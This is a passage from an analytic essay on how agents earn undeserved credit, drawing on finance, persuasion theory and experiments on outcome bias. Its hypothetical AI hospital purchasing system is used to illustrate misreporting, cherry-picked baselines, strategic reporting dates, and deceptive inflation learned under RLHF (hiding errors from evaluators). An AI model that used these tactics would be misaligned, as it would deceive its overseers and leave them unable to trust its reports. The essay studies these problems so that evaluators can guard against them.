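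The theorem shows that such records are possible, but not how common they are. *Do Hedge Funds Deliver Alpha* (Kosowski, Naik and Teo, 2005) found that luck could not explain the performance of the top hedge funds, and that performance persisted from year to year. But its test resampled the funds' own data, so it is poor at detecting the risk of a loss that has not yet appeared in the data. Foster and Young cite work by Agarwal and Naik showing that many share-based funds have payoffs like those from selling insurance against a market crash. Foster and Young note that this does not prove managers are producing such payoffs deliberately.

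### Postponed bonuses, equity stakes and penalties

Fund investors' standard defences against undeserved bonuses include the high-water mark, a rule that pays a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. It doesn't stop a mimic who uses safe bonds as his benchmark, because his fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

Postponing the bonus until the fund closes does not lower a mimic's expected bonus, even though most mimics will have crashed by then. A mimic has a 0.386 chance of surviving ten years, but those who do have multiplied the fund by an extra 2.59. Since 0.386 × 2.59 is 1, the larger fund exactly makes up for the smaller chance of survival. This assumes the manager is patient and indifferent to risk. Foster and Young consider this assumption mild because a cautious mimic could spread his risk by running several funds with independent bets.

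Their dollar example overstates the manager's expected bonus. The fund starts with 100 million dollars in bonds that pay 5%. The manager takes a 2% fee each year and, after ten years, a single bonus of 20% of the gain over the benchmark. A fund that survives grows to 352 million and pays a bonus of 43.3 million. They call this the expected value of the bonus in the working paper, but the manager gets it only if the fund survives. Multiplying by the 38.6% chance of survival gives an expected bonus of about 16.7 million. Discounted at 5% a year, that is about 10 million, compared with the paper's 26 million.

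Even with the correction, postponing payment doesn't solve the problem. By the working paper's formula, the yearly management fees add about 24 million in expectation, bringing the undiscounted total to roughly 41 million for a manager who contributes nothing. In the journal version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) state that the problem remains substantial with postponed payments, clawbacks (taking back bonuses after later losses) and outright penalties. They also say that some *measures* of performance resist manipulation, so the impossibility result applies to pay.

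Requiring the manager to hold an equity stake does not deter him from gambling, because the bet is fair. Suppose he must own 10 million of the 100 million himself. Leaving aside ordinary interest and fees, after ten years his share is worth 25.9 million with probability 38.6% and nothing otherwise, which averages 10 million. He therefore loses nothing on average, and he still collects fees on the other 90 million. He may also be able to cancel the risk on his own share through private trades.

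Penalties come closest to working, but a contract that keeps out mimics also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose the manager has to deposit 20 million, which he loses if the fund crashes. Again leaving out interest, a mimic expects to lose 61.4% of the deposit, or 12.3 million, and has a 38.6% chance of getting his fee, so he will run the fund only if the fee is above 31.9 million. A skilled manager could turn the same 20 million into 51.9 million by investing it himself, so he also wants a fee above 31.9 million. The two thresholds are equal for any deposit and any run of returns.

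Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about contracts. In their model, managers can secretly make any bet that has no expected profit. The best way to fake skill is to secretly sell disaster insurance, adding random noise so that investors can't recognise the trade. A long-term contract can remove the temptation by adjusting the payment dates according to the manager's cumulative performance. This works because gambling cannot affect investors' beliefs in the long run, when true skill comes to light. Their contract is designed to stop managers from gambling, whereas Foster and Young ask whether pay can keep unskilled managers out of the market. Both results depend on time. Makarov and Plantin find that impatient managers are more likely to gamble, and an investor may not have decades to wait.

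Investors can detect the gaming much sooner if they see the manager's positions. An investor who looks at Oz's books in January will find 110 million options on a hurricane and won't need ten years of returns to understand where the profits come from. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not end the gaming without transparency about positions and strategies. In *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2010) call limits on what the manager may trade essential because they prevent him from undoing the incentives in his fee.

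The inspection also has to come before any bad outcome. Holmstrom's cheaper arrangement, in which the principal investigates only after a bad outcome, would fail here because a mimic has no bad outcome until the one that destroys the fund.

### Picking the best of many

An agent can also get an undeserved good record without any agent doing anything unusual, if somebody tries many agents and keeps the one with the best results. Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions of its purchasing system at 20 similar hospital groups. None of the versions saves anything, and each three-year total has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 12 million. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to save about 22 million. If the vendor sells that version to a new hospital group, its expected saving there is zero.

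If the versions do differ a little, choosing the one with the best record helps somewhat. With true savings that vary by 3 million, as before, the best of 20 records will show a saving of about 23 million. The weight on that result is 0.06, so the buyer should expect a true saving of about 1.4 million. This is better than picking at random, but far less than the 23 million a seller would advertise.

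Selection also favours versions with more variable results. Suppose ten of the useless versions are cautious and the other ten take risks that double the noise in their results. The best record will come from one of the riskier versions about nine times in ten. These versions are no better on average and will usually produce the worst record too, but the vendor discards that one. If the vendor then builds its next generation from the winner, the risk-taking carries over, even though neither the engineers nor the versions intended it.

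Rare losses make this worse, because a short trial may contain none. If 100 versions make Oz-like bets with a one in eleven chance of disaster each year, about 75 will have clean records after three years. Testing more versions gives the vendor more clean records to choose from but doesn't make any version more reliable.

### Rare losses outside finance

A purchasing system can't sell hurricane options, but it can stop paying for protection. Suppose the hospitals spend 3 million a year on a reserve of gloves and drugs. Each year there is a one in thirty chance of a supply interruption, which would cost them 120 million without the reserve. That averages 4 million a year, so cutting the reserve loses 1 million a year in expectation. But there is a 90% chance that three years will pass without an interruption, and the committee will then see a saving of 9 million.

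The theorem does not apply to the purchasing system. Oz can aim for any return because he can place a bet of almost any size in the options market. The purchasing system can only save what the hospitals now spend on things like reserves, backup suppliers and inspections, so it can't copy every record that a skilled buyer might produce. But it doesn't need fair odds, because the reserve would be just as easy to cut if an interruption cost 200 million.

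Whether cutting the reserve is rewarded depends largely on how much of the loss the committee counts against the system. If it counts the full 120 million, cutting the reserve has a negative expected reward, and with enough experience a training method could learn this. At 200 hospital groups over three years there would be about 20 interruptions, if they were independent. If the interruption is a port closure that hits every group at once, there is a 90% chance that the data will contain none. And if the worst the committee does is replace the system, so that its reward can't fall below zero, cutting the reserve has a positive expected reward even with unlimited data.

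Penalties may work better here than in Foster and Young's model. A skilled fund manager resents a deposit because he could have invested the money at a high return, whereas a vendor that is good at buying gloves gives up only an ordinary return on its 20 million dollars. Suppose the vendor earns 20% of the reported savings and loses its deposit if the wards run short. If it cuts the reserve, it has a 90% chance of earning 1.8 million, worth about 1.6 million, and a 10% chance of losing 20 million, which costs about 1.9 million. A deposit of 10 million would be too small to deter it. This assumes that a careful vendor almost never runs short, since otherwise it could lose its deposit through bad luck.

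The committee can also inspect more than a hedge fund's investors can, because the orders and stock levels are in the hospitals' own records. It would see that the reserve was gone, but it would still need to know how likely an interruption was. The market price of Oz's options measured the risk, but a shortage of gloves at one group of hospitals has no market price. Foster and Young point out that even when there is a market price, a manager can always claim to have disagreed with the market about the odds. The purchasing system could argue that the chance of an interruption is one in two hundred a year, in which case cutting the reserve was a good decision. Its clean record is weak evidence for that claim, because the probability of three years without an interruption is 98.5% if the system is right and 90% if it is wrong.

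## How explanations and comparisons change who gets the credit

In the dispute over the glove reserve, the finance committee and the purchasing system have the same three years of records, and only their estimates of how likely an interruption was differ. In many disputes about credit, everyone similarly accepts the bills, and the credit depends on which explanation of them the committee believes or what it compares them with.

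### Explaining a record after the fact

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who cannot change or hide any data and can only offer an interpretation. The persuader and a receiver see the same history. The receiver has a prior belief about the thing she wants to know, and a default explanation of how the history came about. After seeing the history, the persuader offers another explanation, and the receiver adopts it if

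Pr(history | new explanation) ≥ Pr(history | default explanation)

She then updates her beliefs as if the explanation she adopted were certainly true.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose that in truth each of his startups has the same chance of success, θ, and that the investor initially thinks every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of this exact record is then

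∫ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%

With this prior, the chance of success on the next attempt after S successes in K attempts is (S + 1)/(K + 2). After three successes in five attempts, it is 4/7, or about 57%.

The persuader answers that "this time is different". He says that something changed after the second startup, so the entrepreneur's chance of success was a fresh draw from then on. The two periods are now independent, and the probability of the record is

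∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%

The record is five times as likely under the false explanation as under the true one, so the investor adopts the false one. Only the last three startups then matter for the forecast, which rises to 4/5, or 80%. The persuader chose the break that helped him most. The other three possible breaks would have given forecasts of 67%, 75% and 67%.

Preferring the explanation that fits better is usually sensible. A vendor whose first two installations lost money and whose next three saved money may have fixed its software. But the persuader here saw the record before choosing where to put the break, and the investor gives the fit as much weight as if the persuader had named the break in advance.

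The persuader can't make her believe just anything. If an explanation makes the history unsurprising, the history can't also be strong evidence of something rare. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the highest probability he can get her to assign to any conclusion is

prior probability of the conclusion / Pr(history | default explanation)

For example, an investor, Pat, believes that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in a fund if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. One fund had high returns last year. By Pat's default explanation, 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year, so the overall chance of high returns is 35%. A broker could claim that only good funds ever have high returns, but then the overall chance would be only 20%, and Pat would find his own explanation more convincing. The broker can raise Pat's belief that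 the fund is good to at most 20/35, or 57%, which is enough for him to invest. If Pat had started at 10%, the limit would have been 33%, and no explanation would have persuaded him.

### Long records and rival explanations

The limit is loose when the data are noisy, because any particular history is then improbable even under the true explanation. The entrepreneur's record, for example, had a 1/60 chance of occurring. If the investor will consider any explanation, the persuader can claim that the best sixtieth of entrepreneurs always produce exactly this record and that nobody else ever does. This explanation fits the record as well as the true one and implies a 99% chance of success. If the hospitals' bill came in under budget in 18 of 36 months, and each month had the same unknown chance of being under budget, that exact sequence has a probability of about one in 336 billion, so the limit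 barely restricts what the persuader can claim.

A longer record also gives a persuader more dates at which to claim that something changed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam simulated records of coin flips in which the persuader could tell the receiver to ignore everything before a date he chose, as long as his explanation fitted the flips better than the true one. His advantage grew with the length of the record. A longer record made it easier to measure the purchasing system's steady monthly saving, but that calculation assumed that nobody was choosing which months to count. The persuader's advantage depends on the receiver considering more explanations as the data accumulate. If he could only ask her to ignore the first one, two or three flips, his advantage would shrink as the record grew.

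*Good to Great*, a management book that Jim Collins published in 2001, shows the same thing with real data. Collins picked 11 companies because they had 15 years of exceptional stock returns, then looked for what their managers had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a "leap" at the start of those 15 years made the companies' 30-year record eight times as likely as an unchanging average return did. When they added nearly 20 years of returns from after the book's publication, the leap became 25% less likely than the unchanging average. The later returns were a fair test because Collins could not have fitted his explanation to them.

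In this model, competition between persuaders brings the receiver back to her prior rather than to the truth. Each side needs an explanation that fits the history better than the other's, and the best possible fit comes from saying that the history was bound to happen. A history that was bound to happen doesn't favor either side's conclusion, so the investor returns to her original 50%. If the purchasing system's vendor and a rival vendor argued this way before the committee, the committee could end up ignoring three years of informative bills. This effect is weaker when the receiver will consider only some explanations.

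Honest advisers are at a disadvantage too, because the truth often fits the data worse than a story made to match them. An adviser who gives only the true explanation of the entrepreneur's record can't stop the persuader from raising the forecast to 99%. If the adviser is willing to give a false explanation that leads to the correct forecast of 57%, he can find one that fits the record 29 times better than the truth, which limits the persuader to 76%.

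### What a more careful evaluator would do

These results depend on a fairly passive receiver. She doesn't think of explanations herself or judge how plausible one is before checking how well it fits the data. She also ignores the persuader's interests and the fact that he spoke after seeing the data. An evaluator can improve on her in each of these ways.

Suppose the investor decides in advance that there is a 10% chance that the entrepreneur's success rate changed at some point, with the four possible breaks equally likely. The probability of the record is 2.5%, 8.3%, 2.8% or 1.7%, depending on the break. The average is 3.8%, only 2.3 times the probability under a constant success rate. The probability she assigns to a change should therefore rise from 10% to about 20%, and her forecast should be 61%. The persuader's story then raises her forecast by 4 percentage points instead of 23.

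General distrust works less well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a receiver who marks down the fit of any explanation that serves the persuader's interest. The investor would need to mark down the fit of "this time is different" by more than 80% to reject it. A receiver that suspicious would also reject many accurate explanations that suit the persuader, and so would learn less from the data.

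Requiring the persuader never to contradict himself also helps little. He can say at each early stage that the results so far were inevitable and prove nothing, then offer his preferred explanation only when the decision is due. A purchasing system could do this by writing "too early to tell" in every quarterly report until the third December.

The committee might therefore demand an explanation before the results are in. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, shows that this can fail if the persuader may offer more than one. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is good, and the vendor offers two stories in advance:

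- Quick savings: good systems always cut costs in the first year, and bad ones always raise them.
- Slow start: good systems always spend more at first to secure better contracts, and bad ones always cut costs at first by skimping.

Both stories gave falling costs a 50% chance, and Aina assumes that the receiver breaks ties in the persuader's favour. If costs fall, the committee therefore adopts the quick-savings story and concludes that the system is good. If costs rise, it adopts the slow-start story and concludes the same thing. With a single explanation, the committee could not reach this conclusion from both results, because a result that would raise its opinion of the system has to be balanced by another that would lower it.

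The trick would have failed if the committee had started at 30%. A fall in costs would have had a 30% chance under the quick-savings story and a 70% chance under the slow-start story, so the committee would have adopted the slow-start story after a fall and concluded that the system was bad. The vendor would then have to make more modest claims. Asking for one explanation with stated odds seems a better rule than asking for explanations early.

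### Choosing which facts to show

A persuader may also be able to choose which facts the evaluator sees. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a persuader who can't falsify data but can decide which variables to disclose. It also cites experiments in which causal stories changed what people believed.

In the paper's example, people with an MBA earn more because ability and social skills make people more likely both to take the degree and to earn well. Job experience also raises earnings but has no connection with taking the degree. A sensible employee who doesn't know this wonders whether the degree raises earnings or whether high earners tend to take it, though neither is true in the example.

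The business school tells the employee about experience but not about ability or social skills. She checks the data and finds that experience and degrees are unrelated overall, but related among people who earn the same amount. She rules out the possibility that high earnings lead people to take degrees, because experience raises earnings and so would then be related to degrees overall. The only causal diagram of these three variables that fits the data has the degree and experience each raising earnings. She reasons carefully from accurate data but wrongly concludes that the degree raises earnings, because she considers only the variables she knows about.

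Her employer will find it harder to correct her. If he tells her only about ability, degrees and earnings will still be related among people of equal ability, because social skills affect both. The degree's apparent effect disappears only once he discloses every common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that establishing a causal link often takes at most two well-chosen variables, while dispelling one takes all the common causes. A receiver this careful has some protection, because nobody can persuade her that causation runs opposite to its true direction.

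A vendor could use the same method. Suppose hospitals with its system have lower bills only because well-run hospitals are more likely both to buy the system and to bargain hard. The vendor adds data on local transport costs, which affect bills but not whether a hospital buys the system. A committee that reasons like the employee will credit the system, and a sceptic would have to identify everything that well-run hospitals do differently. I expect a competent statistician would ask about hidden common causes straight away, which the receiver in this model never does.

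### Choosing the comparison

A persuader can also change the credit by changing the baseline. Suppose the hospitals' costs fell by 8% in the system's first year. Costs across the hospital sector fell by 6%. Before the system arrived, the group's own costs had been falling by 1% a year. The system itself had forecast that costs would rise by 4% without it. If the group had been spending 300 million dollars a year, the committee could credit the system with any of three amounts:

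| Baseline | Expected change without the system | Credited saving | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the sector | 6% fall | 2 points | 6 million |
| The group's earlier trend | 1% fall | 7 points | 21 million |
| The system's forecast | 4% rise | 12 points | 36 million |

All four percentages can be accurate records of what happened or what the system forecast. The sector average seems the best of the three here because it includes the sector-wide fall in prices. It would be a poor choice if most other hospitals had installed similar systems that year, since it would then compare one AI system with others.

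The simplest way for the system to get a favourable comparison is to propose one after the results are in. This inflates the credit even if every baseline is right on average. Suppose the system contributes nothing, and the three baselines have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The most favourable baseline will then show a saving of 2.5 points on average. The committee can prevent this by choosing the baseline before the year starts.

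Choosing the comparison early doesn't help against a pessimistic forecast, because the system made that forecast before the year started. Each extra point of pessimism adds a point of credit. The forecast is also hard to check, because nobody will ever see what costs would have been without the system. The committee could ask the system to forecast costs at hospitals that kept their own staff. If it predicted a 4% rise there and costs fell by 6%, its forecast would be 10 points too high. One such error might be an honest failure to foresee the fall in prices, but errors that favour the system year after year would be harder to excuse. Real schemes that pay for savings against an estimated baseline face the same difficulty.

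The system could also make the comparison group do worse. Suppose it signs exclusive contracts with the cheapest glove suppliers, which saves its own hospitals nothing but forces the other hospitals to buy elsewhere. The other hospitals' costs fall by 4% instead of 6%, and the system's credited saving doubles from 2 points to 4. The baseline records those costs accurately but estimates the counterfactual badly, because they would have fallen by 6% without the system. Unlike a misleading forecast, this harms other people, and the committee won't find the harm in its own accounts.

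The same comparison discourages the system from helping others. If the system shared its supplier research and the sector's costs fell by 7%, its credit would drop to 1 point. Both problems remain when the comparison is an average of six neighbouring hospitals, but a world price index largely avoids them because one hospital group can hardly move it.

### Blame when several causes were each enough

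Subtracting the counterfactual from the actual outcome gives strange answers when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the outcome.

Suppose the regional health authority fines the hospital group if it goes more than 5 million dollars over budget. The purchasing system overpays for gloves by 6 million, and a bad influenza winter adds 7 million, so the group ends up 13 million over budget and pays the fine. Either cost alone would have led to the fine. If the committee tests each cause by removing only that one, it will conclude that neither caused the fine. The system can truthfully report that the group would have paid the fine even without the overpayment.

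Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a structural account of *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular event, that deals with such cases. One first writes down how each event depends on the others. Here there is a fine if overpayment plus influenza costs exceed 5 million. One then asks whether the overpayment would make a difference under some suitable change to the other causes. With a mild winter, the fine depends entirely on the overpayment, so the overpayment counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the influenza. In a later version of the definition, Halpern treats the two together as the cause and each one as part of it.

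Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a measure of how much responsibility each cause bears:

share of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

A cause's share is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. The share measures causal contribution, not duties or authority. For the overpayment, k is 1, so its share is 1/2. If an overspend of 6 million on agency nurses were also found, k would be 2 and the share would fall to 1/3. The system can therefore reduce its share of the blame by finding other causes that were each enough to produce the outcome, even though its own mistake still cost 6 million.

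The answer also depends on how detailed the description is. Suppose the authority issues the fine as soon as the group passes the limit, and the overpayment pushed the group past it in March, a month before the influenza arrived. In an annual description, both causes were sufficient and share the blame. A monthly description shows that the influenza came too late to trigger the fine. If we hold that fact fixed, there would have been no fine without the overpayment, so the overpayment alone caused it. A system responsible for the overpayment therefore has an incentive to report by year, since it would then share the blame.

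When the outcome is an amount of money, the committee can avoid much of this by holding the system responsible for the 6 million instead of for the fine. It can't do this when the outcome is all or nothing, such as a ward running out of ventilator filters.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A purchasing system does far more than a committee can watch. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when people see only part of an AI system's behaviour. In this method, people compare examples of the system's behaviour, and training steers the system towards what they prefer. The paper models an evaluator who sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers whatever looks better given that belief. Standard training then favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

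Write J for a policy's average real performance and J_obs for its average performance as it looks to the evaluator. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's results, counting cases of underestimation as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate in the same way. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If the policy that looks best is worse than the one that is best, switching to it lowers real performance and raises apparent performance, so the left side of the equation goes up. The right side must go up too, so the overestimate E⁺ rises, the underestimate E⁻ falls, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy raises both the overestimate and its apparent performance, and *overjustification* when a policy lowers the underestimate at the expense of its real performance. They prove that the policy that looks best must do at least one of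 these, assuming that each situation always produces the same observation.

They illustrate deceptive inflation and overjustification with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In one case, the agent can run an installation in a way that hides any error messages. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide errors. In the other case, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log by default. If she is too suspicious of an empty log, the agent learns to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read. So becoming more suspicious can replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

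Lang and colleagues also give an example in which these incentives apply to events that the agent doesn't control. The policy tries to hide bad luck, and to reveal good luck even when revealing it makes the outcome worse. In the hospital case, suppose a storm destroys drugs worth 5 million dollars and the system can leave this out of its report. If the committee assumes a 5% chance of such a loss when the report doesn't mention one, it will estimate the loss at 0.25 million, and the system will look 4.75 million better than it should. Now suppose a charity donates drugs worth 5 million, and the committee would assume a 10% chance of such a gift without a report. Spending 0.3 million on a consultant's report to prove the gift makes the system look 4.2 million better, after subtracting the fee, but leaves the hospitals 0.3 million worse off.

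Training can produce this kind of deception without the system intending it. The theorem leaves out a large part of the problem because it assumes that the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues set aside cases such as an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. A purchasing system that writes its own annual report is another such case.

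One remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view when interpreting her feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the software task. With standard training, the agent chose a suboptimal action in all four. With training that accounted for her beliefs, it chose the best action in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. They explain this by noting that a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the agent can't learn from her feedback that she values the two differently.

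Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the approval as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré represent an evaluator's belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present, then work out when her feedback is enough to recover what she values.

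A small example with invented numbers shows the condition. Suppose the committee wants to give 10 points for a saving that comes from good buying and 0 for one that comes from falling prices. After one report it believes that 70% of the saving came from good buying, so it awards 7 points. After another it believes that 20% did, and awards 2. If b and p are the values it places on good buying and falling prices, then

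0.7b + 0.3p = 7 and 0.2b + 0.8p = 2

The only solution is b = 10 and p = 0, so a developer who knows the committee's beliefs can work out what it wants. But if every report leads the committee to believe in the same 70:30 split, the developer has only the equation 0.7b + 0.3p = 7, which also holds if b and p are both 7. A system trained on those second values would learn that a fall in market prices is worth as much as good buying.

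Lang and Forré show that an inexact model of people's beliefs can be enough if it covers every combination of values and feedback possible under the true model. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is theoretical and they did not test it. It would help a developer learn what the committee wants, but the committee would still be wrong about where the saving came from and would keep paying bonuses on that basis.

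## Experiments on people who judge results

The evaluators in these models follow whatever rule the theorist gave them. Experiments test how real people judge results. Unlike a finance committee, the experimenters usually know what the decision-maker knew or which explanation of the record is true.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 descriptions of medical decisions. Some of the descriptions differed only in whether the treatment succeeded. The students rated a decision as better when it had turned out well, even though the decision-maker had known the same things in both cases. Judging a decision by a result that the decision-maker could not have foreseen is called outcome bias.

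Twenty students is a small sample, and because each of them saw both versions of a case, some remembered their first rating and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reran one of the cases with 692 people online and showed each person only one version. In the case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Depending on the version, the man or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

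Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this experiment as the only replication of the 1988 study, and as successful.

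In Holmstrom's theory, a principal pays for outcomes because he can't see what the agent did. The participants here could see the decision and knew the odds, so they could learn almost nothing more from the outcome about whether going ahead was wise. But when Aiyer and colleagues asked whether they *should* take the outcome into account, most said yes, with an average answer of 4.3 out of 5. They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. The group is small, but this result suggests that a committee can't remove the bias just by agreeing that luck shouldn't matter.

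Participants also held the decision-maker more responsible for a success (6.0 out of 7) than for a failure (5.5). If evaluators treated the purchasing system the same way, it would get more credit for its lucky years than blame for its unlucky ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the experiment used only one case, a heart operation. The result also surprised Aiyer and colleagues, since an earlier study of road accidents had found that people hold drivers more responsible when the consequences are severe. The experiment had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

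### An adviser who explains the record

Barron and Fries (2024) studied what happens when everyone can see the results and someone offers an explanation of them. *Narrative Persuasion*, their paper, tests Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory that people adopt whichever explanation fits the record better.

Each round of the experiment pairs an investor with an adviser. Both see whether an invented company succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They know that the company changed its chief executive once, that each chief executive served for at least two years, and that the chance of success was constant under each. The investor has to estimate the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. The closer the estimate, the better the investor's odds of winning a £3.75 bonus.

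The adviser sends him three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success under the old chief executive, and the chance under the new one. She can send any numbers she likes. There are three types of adviser:

- Up advisers do better the higher the investor's estimate is.
- Down advisers do better the lower it is.
- Aligned advisers do better the closer it is to the truth.

The investor knows that the three types are equally common, but not which type he has been paired with.

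In one condition the adviser knows the true date and both true chances. In the other she sees only the same ten results as the investor, and both of them know this, so she has no private information to pass on and a strategic investor would ignore her. Each condition had 180 investors and 180 advisers, who played ten rounds without learning how well they were doing. In both conditions, investors gave higher estimates with an up adviser than with a down adviser, so advisers could move people's beliefs even without extra information.

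It is less clear that the explanation persuaded investors, rather than the number that came with it. In a further test, 180 investors saw an adviser's full message and another 180 saw only her claim about the new chief executive. On average, the two groups ended up equally close to the claim. On a scale from 0 to 100, an explanation that fitted the record very badly left investors about 3 points further from the claim than no explanation, while the best possible fit brought them less than 1 point closer.

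### Moving the date of the change

An example in the study shows how an adviser can use the other two numbers. The chief executive actually changed after year 6, and the chance of success was 66% before the change and 50% after it. An up adviser says the change came at the end of year 3, and that the chance of success was 33% before it and 72% after it.

Suppose the company succeeded once in years 1 to 3, every year in years 4 to 6, and twice in years 7 to 10. This record matches both sets of figures:

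| Date of the change | Successes under the old chief executive | Successes under the new one | Probability of this exact record |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 6 (true) | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.14% |
| After year 3 (claimed) | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 | 0.22% |

The adviser has moved the credit for three good years from one person to another without changing any results. Her account also fits the record about 1.6 times as well as the true one, so an investor who checks the fit will find her more convincing than an honest adviser.

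Advisers in the experiment behaved this way on average. Up advisers claimed a higher chance for the new chief executive than down advisers did, and a lower chance for the old one. Nobody paid the up advisers to make the old chief executive look bad, but doing so made their claim about the new one fit the data.

The purchasing system would have a similar choice of dates if it had worked alongside the old staff for six months before taking over. If bills fell during those months, its report could start from the first pilot order and credit the system with savings on contracts the staff had negotiated. If bills rose, the report could start from the day the last buyer left.

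The claimed date may influence even an investor who rejects the adviser's numbers. In a supplementary analysis, Barron and Fries found that results after the claimed date influenced investors' estimates more than results before it, even after allowing for the extra weight people give to recent years. An evaluator could therefore dismiss an exaggerated saving and still adopt the report's division of the record into "before" and "after".

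### Choosing between an adviser's account and the truth

One set of 180 investors then compared two accounts, one from a human adviser and one from a computer program. In the first round, the program's account gave the true date and both true chances. The adviser saw it before writing her own. The investor then saw both accounts, without knowing which was which, and chose the one he thought gave the more accurate figure for the current chief executive. Investors chose the adviser's account over the program's true one 49% of the time.

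The 49% figure shows that investors did no better than chance at telling the true process from an account that a person had written after seeing the data. It doesn't mean that advisers deceived 49% of the investors, because a third of the advisers had a reason to be accurate, and even a biased adviser may have sent something close to the truth. Ten results are also too few to identify the true process, as the example shows.

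In the next four rounds, the program always sent the true chance for the current chief executive but varied its explanation. In two rounds it used the date and the old chief executive's chance that best fit the record, and in the other two it picked both at random. With the best-fitting explanation, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's account. Since the program's main claim and the company's record were the same either way, the explanation must have caused the difference.

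The human advisers also adapted to the rival program. When its account fitted better, theirs did too, and the up and down advisers exaggerated less, by about 5 points against the best possible rival compared with the worst. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competition can lead the receiver to ignore informative data. In this experiment, competition slightly reduced the advisers' exaggeration, but the program's main claim was always true, and a rival vendor's might not be.

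### Three attempts to protect investors

Barron and Fries also tested three changes that might make investors harder to mislead, with 90 investors in each test. In all three tests, the advisers knew the true process. The table shows how each change affected investors' average error when they had an up or down adviser. Without these changes, the error was 15.3 points.

| Protection | Change in average error | Approximate 95% interval |
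|---|---|---|
| The investor learns the adviser's incentives | −0.7 | −2.7 to 1.2 |
| The investor writes down his own account first | +0.5 | −1.4 to 2.3 |
| The adviser can't see the company's record | −0.1 | −1.6 to 1.3 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the intervals leave room for only a modest benefit.

Disclosing the incentives made investors' estimates depend much less on whether they had an up or a down adviser. But about 30% of the accounts from these advisers were true, and knowing the incentives gave investors no way to tell which. Compared with investors who didn't know the incentives, their error was about 1.6 points smaller when the adviser had lied and 2.4 points larger when she had told the truth. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, although the increase after honest advice is not significant by itself.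 Barron and Fries suggest that the investors' suspicion protected them from lies but kept them from benefiting from honest advice.

The failure of the other two protections is harder to explain. An investor who writes his own account first still has only ten results to base it on, so it may be a poor standard for judging the adviser's. An adviser who can't see the record but knows the true process can still exaggerate the new chief executive's chance and choose the other numbers to suit the record she expects. The hospitals' committee couldn't easily hide the record from the purchasing system anyway, since the system places the orders and will know most of the results before the committee does.

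### Accurate patterns and false causes

Advisers in that experiment could send false numbers. *Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025) tested whether people would also draw false conclusions from advice that described the data accurately.

Suppose the purchasing system opens talks with suppliers in eight of sixteen months. Costs fall in four of the months with talks and in four of the months without, so the talks make no difference. The system enters a "negotiated saving" in the ledger for only the four months that had both talks and a fall in costs. It can then truthfully report that negotiated savings occur only in months with talks, and that costs fell in every month with a negotiated saving.

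A reader might conclude that talks lead to negotiated savings, which in turn lower costs. If so, he would reason that half of the months with talks have a negotiated saving, and that costs always fall in those. Costs also fell in 4 of the 12 months without a negotiated saving, or one in three. Combining these gives

chance of a fall after talks = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

By the same reasoning, the chance without talks is 1/3. The true chance is 1/2 in both cases. He has the causation backwards, because the ledger entry depends on the fall in costs.

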